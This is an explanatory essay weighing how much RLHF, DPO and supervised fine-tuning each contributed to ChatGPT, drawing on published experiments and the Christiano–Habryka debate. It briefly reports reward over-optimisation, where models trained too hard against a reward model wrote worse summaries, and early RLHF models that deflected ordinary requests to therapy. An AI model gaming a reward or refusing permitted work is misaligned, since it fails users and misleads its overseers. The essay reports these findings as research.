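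LIMA and URIAL both used newer base models than GPT-3, trained on far more text. GPT-3's pretraining compute implies about 300 billion tokens, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. *In-Context Alignment* gives 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2. A model trained on nearly seven times as much text may need less help to produce a good answer, even if it has fewer parameters.

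The content of that text may matter as well. By May 2023, according to Gudibande and colleagues, people had already posted ChatGPT conversations widely on the web. The pretraining data of later base models may have included many of them, along with public collections of instructions and answers. Three examples in a prompt would then cue the model to continue a kind of document it had often been trained on. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its training data could not have included any ChatGPT conversations. Meta described Llama-2's training sources only as publicly available, and none of these studies measured how much assistant dialogue was in its models' training data.

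This is less of a problem for LIMA, since Meta released LLaMA less than three months after ChatGPT. GPT-4's base model is also useful here because most of its pretraining data ends in September 2021. With URIAL, it did fairly well on the first turn of MT-Bench but had the largest second-turn gap of all nine models. Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, had almost as large a gap, so a lack of assistant dialogues in pretraining can't fully explain why some base models are harder to turn into chatbots by prompting.

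A stronger base model doesn't always make fine-tuning less important. With prompting alone, Llama-3-70B scored lower on average than Llama-2-70B, but its fine-tuned version scored much higher than Llama-2-70B's. Developers had probably also become better at fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much a thousand excellent demonstrations would have helped GPT-3 in 2021.

### The hypothesis since 2025

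More recent work treats the superficiality of fine-tuning as a matter of degree. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compares a base model, its tuned version, and the base model with only the superficial part of the tuning added. It tests mathematics, toxic language, harmful requests and truthfulness separately. This is better than a single overall score because fine-tuning could be superficial when it teaches a model to refuse and much less so when it improves the model's reasoning.

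The studies of reinforcement learning on mathematics described earlier also had mixed results, so the hypothesis is too strong as an account of all training after pretraining. It remains plausible for the stories, summaries and explanations that most InstructGPT users wanted, for which the base model already had much of the necessary knowledge.

In the Stanford lecture, Yang cites LIMA as evidence that instruction tuning needs few samples, but concludes that RLHF "gets you further than instruction finetuning". Both can be true, since a thousand good examples may be enough to make a model answer the question, and training on comparisons between answers may still make the answer better.

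## What preference training adds to a supervised model

Researchers can test whether preference training improves a supervised model by applying it to a copy of the model and having people judge both versions. In the InstructGPT study, the preference-trained version had a win rate between 58 and 73 per cent, depending on which of the study's figures is used. Similar experiments on summaries, chatbots and small open models narrow this range a little, and some include controls that the InstructGPT study lacked.

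### Summaries that beat their own examples

OpenAI had run such an experiment before it built InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts. They did not need to pay anyone to write demonstrations, because many Reddit users end a long post with their own short summary. They fine-tuned models to imitate these summaries, using about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons from contractors, trained a reward model and ran PPO with a KL penalty, as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT.

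Contractors compared each model's summaries with summaries written by Reddit users. They preferred those of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61 per cent of the time, and those of a supervised model about ten times as large 43 per cent of the time. A perfect imitator of the Reddit users would score 50 per cent, so the supervised model did worse than the examples it was trained on, while the preference-trained model did better. Under the reward model's formula, the small model would beat the large one about 67 per cent of the time.

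In one example, a 20-year-old says he is nervous and asks for tips before his first date, a cycle ride to the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions the date and the beach and asks what to bring. The preference-trained model's summary adds that it is his first date, that they are cycling and that he is nervous. Across the test set, contractors rated the preference-trained models' summaries higher for accuracy, coherence and especially coverage of the important points. The larger preference-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, got the top overall score 45 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the supervised model of the same size.

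Summaries that cover more are usually longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. After adjusting for length, they found that contractors still preferred the preference-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65 per cent of the time.

More training on the same examples would probably not have closed the rest of the gap. The researchers tested whether the probability a supervised model assigns to a summary predicts which of two summaries people will prefer. When both summaries came from preference-trained models, these predictions were no better than chance, and larger supervised models did not reliably do better. The reward model picked the contractors' favourite 62 per cent of the time. The comparisons evidently contained information about quality that the supervised models had not learned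 from imitating Reddit users.

Better examples might have supplied some of that information. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of contractors' time on comparisons. They acknowledge that a fair test would have required a similar amount of time on high-quality demonstrations, which they considered prohibitively expensive. Their supervised model learned from people who were summarising their own posts for strangers and had no reason to take much trouble. The result shows that comparisons can improve on ordinary demonstrations, but not how they would fare against excellent ones.

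### Writing better than the annotators

Anthropic ran a harder test of whether a preference-trained model can outperform the people it might have imitated. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gives excellent answers. Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF model's answers to the writers' about 57 per cent of the time. The researchers caution that the test may not represent real tasks and that nobody was trying to make the model fail.

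*Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced Llama-2-chat, argues more generally that RLHF is fundamentally what lets language models write better than their annotators. Many of Meta's researchers had initially preferred demonstrations because each one gives the model more to learn from than a single choice between answers does. They came to believe that demonstrations have two drawbacks. Annotators write unevenly, so the model learns from their careless answers as well as their good ones. Its performance is also "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". People differ less when they compare answers than when they write them, so a reward model quickly learns to give careless answers low scores.

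Meta's evidence on careless answers is fairly good, since the worst answers gradually disappeared over successive versions of the model. The evidence for a cap is weaker. After collecting 27,540 demonstrations, Meta's researchers compared 180 of them with answers from the supervised model and found, to their surprise, that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. The model had nearly caught up with its annotators before any RLHF. Because of this finding, Meta shifted its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them, and it eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

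### Collecting new comparisons as the model improves

Both projects trained in rounds, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. Bai and colleagues began with a 52-billion-parameter model that had learned to behave like an assistant through context distillation, which Askell and colleagues had used to make a prompt's effect permanent. They added no ordinary supervised stage, so their results show what training on comparisons adds to a model close to a well-prompted base model. Crowdworkers chatted with the models, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. To collect data on harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

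Anthropic's first two batches contained about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic then collected another 22,000 helpfulness comparisons by giving crowdworkers its newest RLHF models, which it retrained roughly every week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained on all the data to those trained only on the first two batches. However, the newer models also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings.

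To remove these differences, Bai and colleagues trained two more models with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the first batch. The other used about 15,000 from each of the three batches, so two thirds of its comparisons involved answers from improved systems. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is strong evidence that comparisons are more useful when the answers are as good as those the model can now write, and it supports the argument for repeated rounds better than anything in the InstructGPT study.

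Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of its chat model, most of them with rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and engineers fine-tune the model on it. Meta added PPO only after the fourth version. By then, Meta's own reward models scored its chatbot above ChatGPT more than half the time, so PPO cannot explain the progress up to that point.

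Meta's reward models may favour the model they helped to train, but the latest version of Llama-2-chat also beat ChatGPT more than 60 per cent of the time when GPT-4 was the judge. Human judges saw almost no difference between the two on about 4,000 prompts. They preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat 36 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 32.5 per cent, and called the rest ties. None of these prompts involved coding or reasoning.

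The results in *Llama 2* are weaker evidence of how much the preference stage contributed, because the human tests compared the finished chatbot with competitors rather than with Meta's own supervised model. Meta also made other changes between versions, such as adding a method after the third to make the model keep to an instruction throughout a conversation. Not every round improved every skill; the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines, and Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from earlier versions to the training data.

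### One model and one set of comparisons

The cleanest human test outside OpenAI comes from a much smaller project, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, had the resulting model write two answers to each of 10,000 further prompts, and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to choose the better of each pair. They then trained several models from the same starting point on the same comparisons. Crowdworkers compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003.

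| Method | What it adds to LLaMA 7B | Human win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nothing | 6.5% |
| Supervised | 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| Supervised, more data | 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| Binary FeedME | Supervised model, then imitation of the preferred answers | 37.9% |
| Expert iteration | Supervised model, then imitation of the reward model's favourite answers | 45.7% |
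| Best-of-1,024 | Supervised model, with the reward model choosing among 1,024 answers to each prompt | 50.7% |
| PPO | Supervised model, then reinforcement learning against the reward model | 55.1% |

The margins of error are under two percentage points. Most of the improvement over the base model came from the demonstrations. Measured by differences in the reward model's scores, the supervised stage added about 2.4 and PPO another 0.4, or about 15 per cent of the total. The formula for converting score differences into win rates implies that the PPO model would beat the supervised model about 61 per cent of the time.

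This division probably overstates the supervised stage's contribution. The demonstrations came from the Alpaca dataset, whose answers text-davinci-003 had written, so the supervised model was imitating the model it was judged against, which had already been through RLHF. Perfect imitation would have produced a win rate of 50 per cent. The supervised model was already close to that limit at 44.3 per cent, and only the methods that used comparisons exceeded it.

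The model trained on 52,000 demonstrations is close to the control that the InstructGPT study lacked. Its training data included demonstrations for the prompts used in the crowdworkers' comparisons and in PPO, so the PPO model had not seen a wider range of requests. The PPO model still did much better. In this test, adding more demonstrations of the same quality did not match the benefit of training on comparisons, although the test doesn't show how much better demonstrations would have helped.

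Another control, Binary FeedME, treats the answer that crowdworkers preferred in each pair as a new demonstration. It did worse than the supervised model, so the benefit of the comparisons didn't come simply from having more approved answers to copy. This makes sense, since the better of two answers from a mediocre model may still be mediocre.

Best-of-1,024 achieved about three fifths of PPO's improvement over the supervised model without any further training of the language model. Choosing among only 16 answers did equally well. So the reward model had learned a good deal about what people wanted, and a developer could use some of it without reinforcement learning, but would have to generate 16 answers for every one shown.

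The source of the comparisons mattered as much as the method. When GPT-4 made the choices instead of people, PPO reached 50 per cent. Dubois and colleagues also simulated a group of inconsistent raters with 13 automatic judges, reversing a quarter of their choices at random. PPO trained on those comparisons scored 43 per cent, no better than the supervised model it started from. The starting model and algorithm were the same throughout, but the gain ranged from about 11 percentage points to nothing.

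The main weakness of the result is that the PPO model's answers were longer, averaging 637 characters against the supervised model's 278. (The paper gives the 637 figure in tokens, but it limited answers to 300 tokens, so it must mean characters.) When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the supervised model listed them in one sentence, while the PPO model briefly explained each one. The explanations may well be more helpful, but the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, and Dubois and colleagues report no human win rates adjusted for length.

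The length problem also explains why the 7-billion-parameter PPO model scored slightly higher than ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a related automatic evaluation without that limit, ChatGPT won 89 per cent of the time and the PPO model 44 per cent.

### Comparisons without reinforcement learning

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons, from the formula already described for the best possible distribution under a KL penalty. That formula turns rewards into probabilities, but it can also be solved for the reward:

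r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

π₀ is the supervised model and π is the model after training. Z(x) is the sum that the formula divides by to make the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it for a real language model, because it covers every possible answer. But comparing two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels out.

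The earlier example with three possible answers shows how this works. With β = 1, training lowered the probability of answer A from 0.6 to 0.28 and raised that of answer B from 0.3 to 0.38. The difference between their rewards is

log(0.38/0.3) − log(0.28/0.6) = 0.24 + 0.76 = 1.00,

which is exactly the difference the example started with. One can therefore read the rewards from how far the probabilities have moved. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the ordinary reward-model loss, which gives, for each pair,

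loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the other one. Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, with β = 1. The difference is then log 4, or 1.39. The model's implied chance of ranking the pair correctly rises to 80 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.22. The pair's weight in further updates also drops, from 0.5 to 0.2. The researchers found that without this weighting, the model could produce degenerate text.

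In theory, DPO and RLHF pursue the same goal. Rafailov and colleagues compared them on Reddit summaries, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected and a supervised version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's about 57 per cent. Human volunteers preferred DPO to PPO in 58 per cent of 272 judgements. They preferred PPO to the supervised model in 57 per cent of 122 judgements, a margin small enough to be partly chance. Combining the two human results with the usual formula suggests that DPO would beat the supervised model about 65 per cent of the time.

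Rafailov and colleagues invented DPO, so they are not the most neutral people to compare it with PPO, which is hard to run well. On dialogue, they tried a publicly available PPO model and could not get it to do better than a plain base model. They used the best of 128 answers as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well. PPO also got much worse when they sampled at higher temperatures. These results make a good case that DPO is easier to use, but they don't show that carefully tuned PPO would do worse.

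Other researchers' results on whether a reward model helps are mixed. In *AlpacaFarm*, automatic judges gave both DPO and PPO a win rate of 46.8 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent for the supervised model. The paper's text says that methods without a reward model do not perform well, which fits its result for Binary FeedME but not its figure for DPO. *AlpacaFarm* did not test DPO with human judges. Swamy and colleagues found that training a reward model on a set of comparisons and applying it to new summaries clearly beat applying DPO directly to the same comparisons.

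This disagreement is about which method gets more out of the comparisons. In both studies that include a supervised baseline, DPO improved on that baseline at least as much as PPO did. If OpenAI had known about DPO in 2022, it could probably have obtained much of InstructGPT's last improvement without reinforcement learning, so the credit belongs more to the comparisons than to PPO. The method still matters, though. Dubois and colleagues also trained a model on answers labelled as preferred or not, then asked it for a preferred one. It scored 32.4 per cent with the automatic judges, below the supervised model.

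### Scores that raters don't decide

Preference training can also change results on tests with fixed answers. Bai and colleagues tested base and RLHF models on knowledge, common sense and reading. RLHF made the small models worse, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better than their base versions when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about equally well when it did.

RLHF seems to have helped Anthropic's larger models in the same way that worked examples help a base model, so it improved their results only when the prompt had no examples. This fits the idea that RLHF mainly makes existing abilities easier to reach. Models that had first been fine-tuned on code also wrote better programs after RLHF on ordinary conversations. The researchers suggest that these models had become better at following instructions in general.

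The result looks inconsistent with the alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues found in a larger model, perhaps because the two studies mostly used different tests. The Anthropic average did not include the kinds of test on which InstructGPT's performance losses persisted. InstructGPT also improved on HellaSwag, which both studies used.

Summarisation is a better test of whether preference training teaches something general. Stiennon and colleagues had models trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles. The preference-trained model did much better than the supervised one. It came close to a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, even though its summaries were much shorter. What it had learned about covering the main points evidently carried over from Reddit to news.

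Scores on difficult problems improve more with reinforcement learning on checkable answers than with RLHF. In the results described earlier, reinforcement learning of this kind nearly doubled a small model's score in competition mathematics, while RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam average. The models and tests are too different to compare directly, but learning which explanation of the moon landing a rater prefers does little to help a model solve algebra problems.

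### How large the gain is, and when it disappears

The table shows how often people preferred the preference-trained model to a supervised one. Some figures are estimates from the reward model's formula, and these are rough because they assume that people's preferences follow it.

| Experiment | Judges | Win rate over the supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, PPO, against a supervised model ten times as large | Contractors | About 67% (implied) |
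| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | Contractors | 58–73%, depending on the method of calculation |
| Dubois and colleagues, PPO | Crowdworkers | About 61% (implied) |
| Rafailov and colleagues, PPO | Volunteers | 57% |
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO | Volunteers | About 65% (implied) |

A win rate of 60 or 65 per cent is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than getting a base model to answer at all. In at least two of these experiments, part of the win rate was due to longer answers.

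Training too hard against the reward model can turn the gain into a loss. Stiennon and colleagues trained models with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, contractors liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually higher rewards went with worse summaries. KL divergence was sensitive to the penalty coefficient β, and halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the divergence from 3.8 to 19. Bai and colleagues found a similar problem after splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples, then the score from the reward model used in training rose faster.

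Comparisons also become less informative as the answers get closer in quality. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7 per cent of annotators' choices correctly when they rated one answer significantly better, but only 54.7 per cent when they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. At Anthropic, the reward model's accuracy fell from 74 per cent on the first batch of comparisons to 67 per cent on answers from the latest RLHF models. Each further improvement therefore probably takes more comparisons, or more careful ones.

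Sharma et al. and *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* suggest that preference training also adds less when the demonstrations are good. The Reddit experiment fits this pattern, since its examples were ordinary and the gain from comparisons was large.

Training on comparisons can also teach a model to deflect requests instead of helping. Some of Anthropic's early RLHF models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues believe the models were trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, because refusing or deflecting a request is much easier to learn than answering it well. They partly fixed the problem by including more requests for help in the reinforcement learning.

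## What else changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI released several models that the general public hardly noticed. Its "Model index for researchers", a web page since withdrawn but still archived, lists how it trained them. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), working at the Allen Institute for AI, pieced together more of the history in *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*, released 11 days after ChatGPT. The table combines these accounts with OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT.

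| Model | Base model | Fine-tuning | Dialogue data | Access | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | None | None | API | – |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Demonstrations | None reported | API | Supervised fine-tuning |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME | None reported | API | Top-rated model answers joined the demonstrations |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | None | None | API | New pretraining, with newer text and a lot of code |
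| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME | None reported | API | FeedME on the new base |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Reward model and PPO | None reported | API | Reinforcement learning, perhaps with newer data |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Demonstrations, reward model and PPO | Conversations that trainers wrote and ranked | Free web page | Dialogue data, a chat box and no charge |

The InstructGPT models that became the default on OpenAI's API in January 2022 were not trained in the same way as the PPO models in the InstructGPT paper, though many people assumed they were the same models. According to a side note in OpenAI's announcement, the API models learned from the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different" method, listed in the index as FeedME. The index lists only text-davinci-003 under PPO, and OpenAI released that model a few days before ChatGPT. Developers who found in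 early 2022 that GPT-3 had begun to follow instructions were therefore probably using a model trained without any reinforcement learning.

OpenAI also used the name InstructGPT for text-davinci-002 and -003, which it built on GPT-3.5. This explains Fedus's remark that InstructGPT and ChatGPT shared a language model.

### A newer base model, trained on code

OpenAI didn't announce the change of base model at the time. text-davinci-002 looked like the next version of text-davinci-001, and the name "GPT-3.5" became public only with the index. For months, people who compared davinci with text-davinci-002 usually didn't know that the two had different base models as well as different kinds of training.

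Fu and colleagues argue that code-davinci-002 was probably a separately pretrained model rather than GPT-3 with extra training. Its training data runs to 2021, while GPT-3's stops in 2019. It can also take in 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 2,048 for GPT-3. Extending a finished model's window that far can seriously harm the model.

The new model was also trained on far more code. The code dataset OpenAI described for Codex, its earlier programming model, was 159 gigabytes, about 28 per cent of the size of GPT-3's whole training set. Fu and colleagues suspect that training on code also taught the model to solve problems by writing out intermediate steps. text-davinci-001 was poor at this despite its fine-tuning, while a much smaller model trained on code could do it. They admit that this is only a correlation, and they softened one of their claims after a reader pointed out that text-davinci-001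 could reason in steps, though much less well.

Some of what people liked about ChatGPT in 2022 probably came from this pretraining. Someone who pasted in a broken program and got a working one benefited from a model trained on a great deal of code. Longer conversations also became possible because of a larger context window, which PPO doesn't provide. The models text-davinci-002 and -003 could handle about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), twice GPT-3's limit. One developer who had spent the month before ChatGPT's release experimenting with GPT-3 found the two interfaces about equally convenient and said the major shift was the longer memory.

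When ChatGPT's makers spoke to Heaven, they were most likely comparing it with other GPT-3.5 models, not with the GPT-3 of 2020. Schulman said that the models' benchmark scores hardly differed, and Leike said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. "Almost a year" is a little generous, since Fu and colleagues date text-davinci-002 to May or June 2022 and developers remember it from March. These remarks are good evidence that the last step before ChatGPT added little capability, but much weaker evidence about what changed in the two years before that.

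### How FeedME used people's judgements

FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on answers from earlier models that raters scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The model imitates both in the same way. FeedME doesn't use a reward model or train the model on what was wrong with lower-scoring answers.

This loses the distinction between competent and outstanding answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that three quarters of the answers with a score of 7 are competent and one quarter are outstanding. A model that imitates all of them will produce the same mix, and repeating the process won't change that, because the scale has no score above 7. If raters instead compared the answers in pairs and preferred an outstanding answer to a competent one 73 per cent of the time, a reward model would learn a score difference of 1. With β = 0.5, the formula for the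 best distribution multiplies the odds of an outstanding answer by e², or 7.4, which raises the share of outstanding answers from 25 to 71 per cent.

FeedME still depends on human judgments, and some researchers count repeated rounds of it as a simple kind of reinforcement learning. It fits the loose sense of "RLHF" but not the narrow one. Leike said the top-scoring answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few base models if any, but he didn't say whether any of the models had been trained with PPO. If any had, text-davinci-002 picked up some of the effects of RLHF indirectly, much as Vicuna did by imitating ChatGPT.

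### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were the closest the public had to a controlled test of RLHF on GPT-3.5. They had the same base model, their training data both ended in June 2021, and developers used them through the same API, so neither had the advantage of a chat page. OpenAI's documentation described text-davinci-002 as similar in capability to text-davinci-003 but trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

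Comparing text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 still doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI said that it generally used the best datasets available when it trained each model, so text-davinci-003 may have learned from better prompts and demonstrations. It had supervised fine-tuning before PPO and may also have gone through FeedME, in which case it had more training. OpenAI could also have continued its pretraining. These differences would make RLHF look more effective than it was. But if PPO models wrote some of text-davinci-002's training examples, that would make RLHF look less effective, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which bias is larger.

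The published results show no large jump in capability, though they don't measure ease of use. When researchers tested six of OpenAI's models, from davinci to a version of ChatGPT, on 21 language-understanding datasets, overall ability did not rise steadily from one model to the next, especially after OpenAI introduced RLHF. Fu and colleagues report that on many benchmarks neither text-davinci-002 nor text-davinci-003 could outperform code-davinci-002, the model both were based on.

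The evidence on ease of use is mainly descriptive. Fu and colleagues warned in December 2022 that there were almost no strict statistical comparisons, and relied on what the research community had noticed. They reported that text-davinci-003 wrote longer answers than text-davinci-002, did better on requests without worked examples, and recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which FeedME had weakened. They credited that recovery to the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into PPO, rather than to the human feedback.

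Developers' impressions were similar. One who had used the API on most days for a year said the big improvement came with the move from davinci to text-davinci-002, and that the gains from text-davinci-003 were "decidedly less clear". Another agreed, because davinci had to be coaxed into a suitable context, while text-davinci-002 would usually at least try to follow instructions. The move to text-davinci-002 also included a new base model, so fine-tuning can't explain all of that improvement. Both developers were also experienced at writing prompts, so they would be the least likely to notice if a model had become easier for everyone else to use.

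Fu and colleagues conclude that RLHF produced most of the new behaviour in text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT because it is the most prominent difference between those models and text-davinci-002. That is a fair guess for text-davinci-003, but it goes beyond their evidence for ChatGPT. They credit RLHF with ChatGPT's ability to hold a conversation, even though their own summary table lists dialogue training as well.

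### A pattern blamed on RLHF by mistake

In the autumn of 2022, a pseudonymous researcher called janus published an essay about the strangely narrow range of text-davinci-002's outputs, which researchers call mode collapse. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the model put much of its probability on 97, and some stories kept reaching the same ending. The essay's title attributed this to RLHF.

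Several people in a position to know then told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus changed the title, added a correction and apologised for spreading the error. For months, janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and none of them had objected. janus couldn't remember how the assumption had become a certainty. OpenAI's side note about a slightly different method had been public since January.

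People at Conjecture, an AI safety company, later repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which really had been trained with RLHF. It didn't collapse onto 97. When they compared how evenly the models spread their probability over the possible numbers, the base model was not consistently the most even. (They first used davinci as the base model, then switched to code-davinci-002 after readers corrected them.) They also tried one of the story prompts on davinci, which had no fine-tuning, and in 6 of 10 attempts it produced the ending in which someone leaves. That ending had looked like a symptom of text-davinci-002's training.

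RLHF may still make models narrow. Variety in the next word is a poor measure of variety in whole texts, since differently worded stories can end the same way. An earlier RLHF model often ended its stories with a wedding party. One user who tried to write Japanese verse with both models got no usable poem from text-davinci-003 because everything sounded like a greetings card, while text-davinci-002 changed topic and form easily. The correction does show that supervised fine-tuning could produce behaviour that many informed people took as a sign of RLHF. The same mistake is easy to make about good behaviour. For most of 2022, anyone who cited the API's InstructGPT models as proof of what RLHF could do was crediting RLHF with the results of supervised fine-tuning.

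### Training on conversations

Fedus credited conversational data with a "big positive impact" on ChatGPT. This data overlapped with RLHF because some of it consisted of comparisons between replies. Leike told Heaven that OpenAI merged all these judgements into one training run.

Those comparisons taught the model behavior that matters mostly in conversation. Leike wanted it to ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear, to say that it was an AI system and not to claim abilities it lacked. The phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" emerged because raters ranked it highly, though nobody had explicitly put it in. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the model had learned in the same way to refuse requests. Training on preferences did change the model's behavior, though not every user would call a refusal or a disclaimer helpful.

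Schulman gave a fuller account in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the task given to OpenAI's instruction-following models, completing a text "in a nice or helpful way", was poorly defined and confused both the model and the people labelling the data. With a chat assistant, people had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like, so the labels became easier to produce and the model's personality became more coherent. On this account, the dialogue format improved the training regardless of the algorithm. OpenAI eventually mixed its instruction and chat datasets to combine their strengths.

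Patel then asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that with GPT-3.5 available, an outsider could have made something "decently close", but not with a single round of training on human-written text. Even excellent demonstrations may be hard for a model to fit, because the model might not have been able to write them itself. He said that with several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, "you could have gotten pretty close".

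This is probably the most informative statement anyone at OpenAI has made about the preference stage. Schulman led the work on ChatGPT and is best known for reinforcement learning, so he had little reason to play down its role. If he is right, neither a reward model nor PPO was essential. But his alternative still has humans repeatedly judge the model's own answers, and he said it looks "a bit more like RL". That makes it closer to FeedME than to training on a single set of a thousand written examples.

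He also considered the reverse case, a model with RLHF but without ChatGPT's dialogue training. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released an instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning, which must be text-davinci-003. He said that this model with a chat wrapper would also have been fairly close to ChatGPT. He considered it good at writing and poetry, though the Japanese verse example suggests otherwise. He rated it worse than ChatGPT at factual accuracy and at knowing its own limits. So a wrapper could supply much of the format, while ChatGPT's own training seems to have made the answers more trustworthy.

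### A free page with a chat box

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 combined a better model with an easier way to reach one. The chat page made the model more helpful by keeping the conversation in view, so a user who got a poor answer could say what was wrong with it. Schulman told Heaven that people could get to what they wanted "by going back and forth". Free access brought in more users but didn't improve the answers.

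The interface can't be the full explanation, since other companies had already released chatbots to the public. According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, Meta's BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta took down Galactica after three days. Some OpenAI employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. These failures don't prove that RLHF made the difference, however. BlenderBot was built on OPT, Meta's counterpart to the original GPT-3, and Fu and colleagues note that many people who tried OPT considered it "just bad" next to text-davinci-002, a model trained without PPO.

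Users disagreed about how much the interface explained the excitement over ChatGPT. One had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. That user doubted that convenience was the main reason for the excitement, but admitted that the earlier prompts might have been poor. Others thought the older models had been nearly as good for months, and that people noticed because ChatGPT had a convenient, free web page.

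Even the number of people who used ChatGPT is uncertain. The bank UBS estimated from web-traffic data that it had 100 million monthly users and about 13 million different visitors a day. Khaleej Times, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, reports more than 30 million users and roughly 5 million visits a day two months after the launch. Either number of users would make ChatGPT one of the fastest-growing software products in history, but these figures don't show how many of those people text-davinci-003 would have served just as well on the same web page.

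### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

The most detailed public argument about how much credit RLHF deserves was on the forum LessWrong in January 2023. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method at OpenAI against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many obvious problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this claim so soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and therefore the reason for most of ChatGPT's success.

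Christiano and Habryka both had a stake in the question. A low estimate of RLHF's effect made Christiano's research look less harmful, and Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Their disagreement rests on several premises, some better supported than others.

Other important things changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, contrary to Habryka's premise. He guessed that GPT-3 had received no major updates in the meantime, but Christiano answered that GPT-3.5 was significantly more capable than GPT-3, and the lineage supports him. Habryka's mistake is understandable, because OpenAI had hidden the change of base model behind a version number until a few weeks before ChatGPT. Christiano added that ChatGPT was trained as a conversational assistant for end users instead of as a tool for developers, that far more people could easily access it, and that the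 public had not appreciated the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was.

They also disagreed about how far RLHF improves on supervised training. Christiano called the difference between text-davinci-002 and -003 modest, citing head-to-head comparisons that he didn't identify. His description fits the human tests in other experiments, where the preference-trained model usually won about 60 per cent of the time. The best reply, from other participants, was that averages over ordinary requests are a poor guide to a model's worst answers. One guessed that RLHF does only a little to produce good responses but more to prevent bad ones. Another said that he asked ChatGPT for five answers and kept the best, so the worst didn't matter to him. But most people read the one answer they get, so a rare terrible answer makes the model less helpful to them.

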